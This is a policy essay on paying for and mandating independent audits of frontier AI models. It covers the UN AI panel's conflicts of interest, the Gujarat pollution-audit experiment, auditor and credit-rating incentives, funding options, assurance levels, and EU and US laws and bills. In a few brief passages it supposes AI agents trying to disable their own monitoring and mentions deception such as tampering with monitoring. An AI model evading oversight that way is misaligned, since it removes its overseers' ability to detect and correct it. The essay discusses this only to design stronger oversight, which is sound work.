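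The dispute over the United Nations' AI panel shows how hard it is to avoid such ties by turning to a larger body. The General Assembly approved the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, over American opposition, and the UN's secretary-general promised that it would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026). The panel assesses evidence from others and doesn't test models itself. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists 40 members and two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

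Arguments about conflicts of interest on the UN's AI panel began when its members were appointed. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine objected that the expert Russia nominated had close links to Russian institutions, including a senior role at a state-owned bank. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that governments founded the panel without settling how it would make its rules of procedure. For the UN's climate panel, by contrast, a body of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

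The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticized the panel for not disclosing how much each funder had given, although it named them. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

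Ties of this kind are easy to find. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit whose early backers included the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. Bengio has spent years warning that companies like Anthropic are building something dangerous, so this tie gives little reason to think the panel goes easy on them. A critic could more plausibly suspect that these donors favour people who take catastrophic risks seriously. The UN could, with little effort, publish the amounts and each member's interests so that readers can judge for themselves.

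The panel's choice of evidence may matter more than its donors. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, found that the report's claims about Mythos rested on two Anthropic pages and a blog post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's launch programme. AISI had run its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It also found a significant improvement in hacking ability, so the panel could have supported much the same conclusion without relying on the company that sells the model.

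## How could outside evaluation be paid for and required by law?

In most industries, the company being inspected chooses and pays the inspector. Public institutes are too small to examine every frontier model closely, so a law requiring outside evaluation will probably have to rely on private evaluators too. Like other inspectors who want to keep a customer, they will be tempted to go easy on the companies that pay them. Economists have tested a remedy in a real market outside AI.

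### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Despite these strict rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000.

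Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning.
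4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end the researchers re-measured a sample of those too.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke particle readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

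Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported differently under each, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because it depends partly on a few comparison plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

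Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It seldom used its harshest penalties for small ones, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price.

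### What might not transfer to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The re-checks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney, but two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores from the same model, as in the invented hacking test. A bonus for matching the re-check would reward evaluators for using the same methods as everyone else and punish one who found a dangerous ability that the others had missed. It would be safer to have the second team repeat the evaluator's test from the evaluator's records, and to pay a bonus only for tests that others can reproduce.

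The small number of AI assessments and evaluators is another problem. With 20% of readings re-checked, an auditor in Gujarat who faked ten had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one re-checked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator doing two assessments a year would have only a 36% chance. Random assignment also needs enough candidates. The Gujarat sample had around 40 audit firms, but only two or three groups may be able to competently test a frontier model's knowledge of biological weapons.

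Gujarat also had legal pollution limits and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Honest reports led to cleaner plants because the regulator was ready to act on them. An honest report on an AI model might have no effect beyond brief bad publicity for the developer.

The easiest part to copy is probably having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator and set the fee in advance. This can be done even if nobody agrees on how to measure a model's true ability.

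### Lessons from accountants and credit raters

Large economies have mostly let companies choose their own inspectors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company it also audited, and Tech Policy Press blames those fees for Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and collects compulsory fees from the companies those firms audit.

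But American companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't require it. Rotation might not have been enough, since Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting.

Credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell a package of mortgages paid an agency to rate it, and could try another agency if the first one refused the top rating. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives the top rating to 20% of bad packages, independently of the others. A bank that asks three agencies and uses the best rating will get the top rating for 49% of its bad packages, even if none of the agencies is corrupt.

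Credit rating agencies may also bend their standards. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

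An AI developer could shop around in the same way by hiring three evaluators privately and publicising the most reassuring report. A public register that listed each evaluation before the work started would make this much harder to hide. It would cost very little and could begin before anyone settles who should pay for evaluations.

### Five ways to pay

| | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can dismiss the evaluator |
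|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | The fund's managers | The fund's managers, but developers can stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | Developers | A public body or an independent administrator | The same body, under published rules |
| Public grant | Taxpayers | A ministry or research agency | The ministry or agency |
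| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Donors |

None of these arrangements gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model. A developer that can't dismiss an evaluator can still refuse it access, so even an independent fund would need either a law or the developer's consent.

Tech Policy Press published a detailed plan for a voluntary fund in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The amount seems reasonable, but capital spending is an awkward basis because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so the owners of the data centres would pay for much of the testing of other companies' models. A charge of 0.05% on research and development spending instead would have raised $9.5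 million from OpenAI, which spent $19 billion in 2025.

A voluntary fund also lasts only as long as its contributors want it to. Meta set up a trust with $130 million for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still depends on the company to add more money to the trust.

A levy makes payment compulsory. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992, and they can't choose the reviewer. But the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, so the companies have some influence over how the agency works.

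Insurers could also pay. An insurer that covers the damage loses money if an evaluator is too lenient, so it has a strong interest in accuracy, at least up to the limit of the policy. If the policy pays out no more than $50 million, the insurer has little reason to investigate whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $10 billion. Brundage and colleagues think funding by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any one funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

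I would rank the levy first, provided an independent administrator assigns the work. Public grants and philanthropy would still be useful for studying risks that neither the developers nor the administrator had thought of.

 

### How much assurance the money buys

An "audit" can mean anything from three weeks with a model to years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit could have found. Brundage's institute, AVERI, campaigns for such audits, and some of the $7.5 million it has raised came from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

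| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless safety work and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment |
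| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At level 3, they would have access to everything, and someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. A level 4 audit should be able to convince a hostile government that the company was keeping to a treaty.

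Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. An audit costing $5 million a year would be less than 0.03% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. Finding enough qualified people and getting the company to open its records would be much harder than paying for the audit.

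Anyone can use the levels to judge how much weight an auditor's claim deserves. For example, "Auditors found no evidence of hidden training runs" means very little at level 1, because a level 1 audit wouldn't have found such runs even if they existed.

### When the evidence is missing

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a licensed private body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper, proposes a full system for running them, in which companies would have to pay into a common fund and an administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither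 the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

Before starting, the evaluator would write down the question, the methods and the evidence it needed. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If important evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that as its finding.

Suppose a developer makes ten safety claims. The evaluator confirms eight and can't check the other two because the developer withholds the records. A report that lists only failures would list none. Under the paper's rule, the report would have to show that eight claims passed and two could not be assessed, so the developer would gain much less by withholding the records.

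Financial auditors can already decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts if they don't get enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when an AI company refuses access without a good reason.

The rule could lose its force if evaluators used it too often. Evidence may be missing because a company hid it or because nobody yet knows how to measure what is being evaluated, and the second is common in AI. Evaluators should state which reason applies. Otherwise almost every report would contain the words "insufficient evidence", and readers would learn to ignore them.

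The proposed system also needs several institutions that don't yet exist, and it might be slow. The paper says that leading labs release a new model about every two months, and that a finding about one version shouldn't automatically apply to the next. If an evaluation took two months and a dispute over access took another, the report would often describe a model that the developer had already replaced. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by proposing to check each thing as often as it changes. Auditors could review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and leave frequent small changes to automatic monitoring.

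### The laws in force

| | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who selects the evaluator | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | The developer | The developer judges whether the risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can intervene |
| California and New York | No | The developer, if it uses one | Nothing automatic |
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the attorney general can seek fines |

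The European Union's code is voluntary, but signing it helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to independent outside evaluation of their most capable models. They can skip it if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

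The EU's penalties are the strongest of the three. If a model poses a serious risk, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, so the developer doesn't choose them.

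California and New York require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report how involved outside evaluators were. Neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer in either state could lawfully report that it had used no outside evaluators.

Illinois became the first state to require audits when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the results. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

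These rules stop the crudest kinds of influence, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. It's also unclear what counts as a "financial interest", such as whether Anthropic's partnership with Accenture to sell AI services would rule out Accenture as its auditor.

The audit also checks only whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its own framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. The law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a thousand people in separate conversations, that would probably fall outside the definition.

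After a bad audit, Illinois's law requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send it to the state, but the state can't stop a release. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. OpenAI spent $3 million about every 46 minutes in 2025, so the fines matter less than the embarrassment. The law also protects safety staff who report violations, which could give auditors information the company would rather withhold.

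Other states have made outside evaluation voluntary. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official recognition as IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and a company that passes their checks can use the result to support its defence in some lawsuits. This encourages companies to volunteer, but it also encourages them to look for the most lenient IVO.

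### The bills before Congress

A federal law could replace this patchwork. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, proposed audits twice a year by IVOs licensed by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and would have overridden some state laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.

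Licensing limits who may evaluate models, but someone still has to choose among the licensed evaluators. Unless the law gives that choice to someone else, the developer can pick the most lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies.

By December there were three major proposals in Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much the developer has to do first:

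- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace, a developer might release nine models in that time.

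Anthropic has also proposed a bill, with a much higher threshold for government action. According to the IVO paper, the government would step in under this draft only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An evaluator might find strong evidence of a serious danger but be unable to show that it was imminent.

### Who has to prove what?

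A law can require testing and still leave the public to prove that a model is dangerous. If developers may release anything that an evaluator hasn't shown to be harmful, people with less money, time and information than the developer have to find any problem before launch. A test that finds nothing counts in the developer's favour, even if it was too short to find much. Drug companies, by contrast, have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it.

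The law, rather than testing itself, assigns the burden of proof when it specifies what happens if the evidence is weak. In the earlier example, agents might try to disable their monitoring once in 10,000 runs, so 3,000 clean transcripts were only weak evidence that they never do. On that same evidence, the company can carry on if the public has to prove danger, but it needs to supply many more transcripts if it has to prove safety.

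Of the three proposals in Congress, the MONITOR Act does the most to put the burden of proof on developers, because they would have to wait for approval. Treating insufficient evidence as a finding would also help, provided the regulator could refuse approval on that basis.

Nobody can currently prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every respect, so a law that required such proof would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly instead of presenting it as a testing requirement. A more workable law would require developers to prove specific claims, such as that their monitoring covers all internal use of a model, or that they can detect an attempt to steal its weights.

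Requiring developers to prove their models safe would also make their own tests more important and give them more reason to produce reassuring results, the same incentive drug companies have. The law would therefore need to include funding for unannounced re-checks like those in Gujarat.
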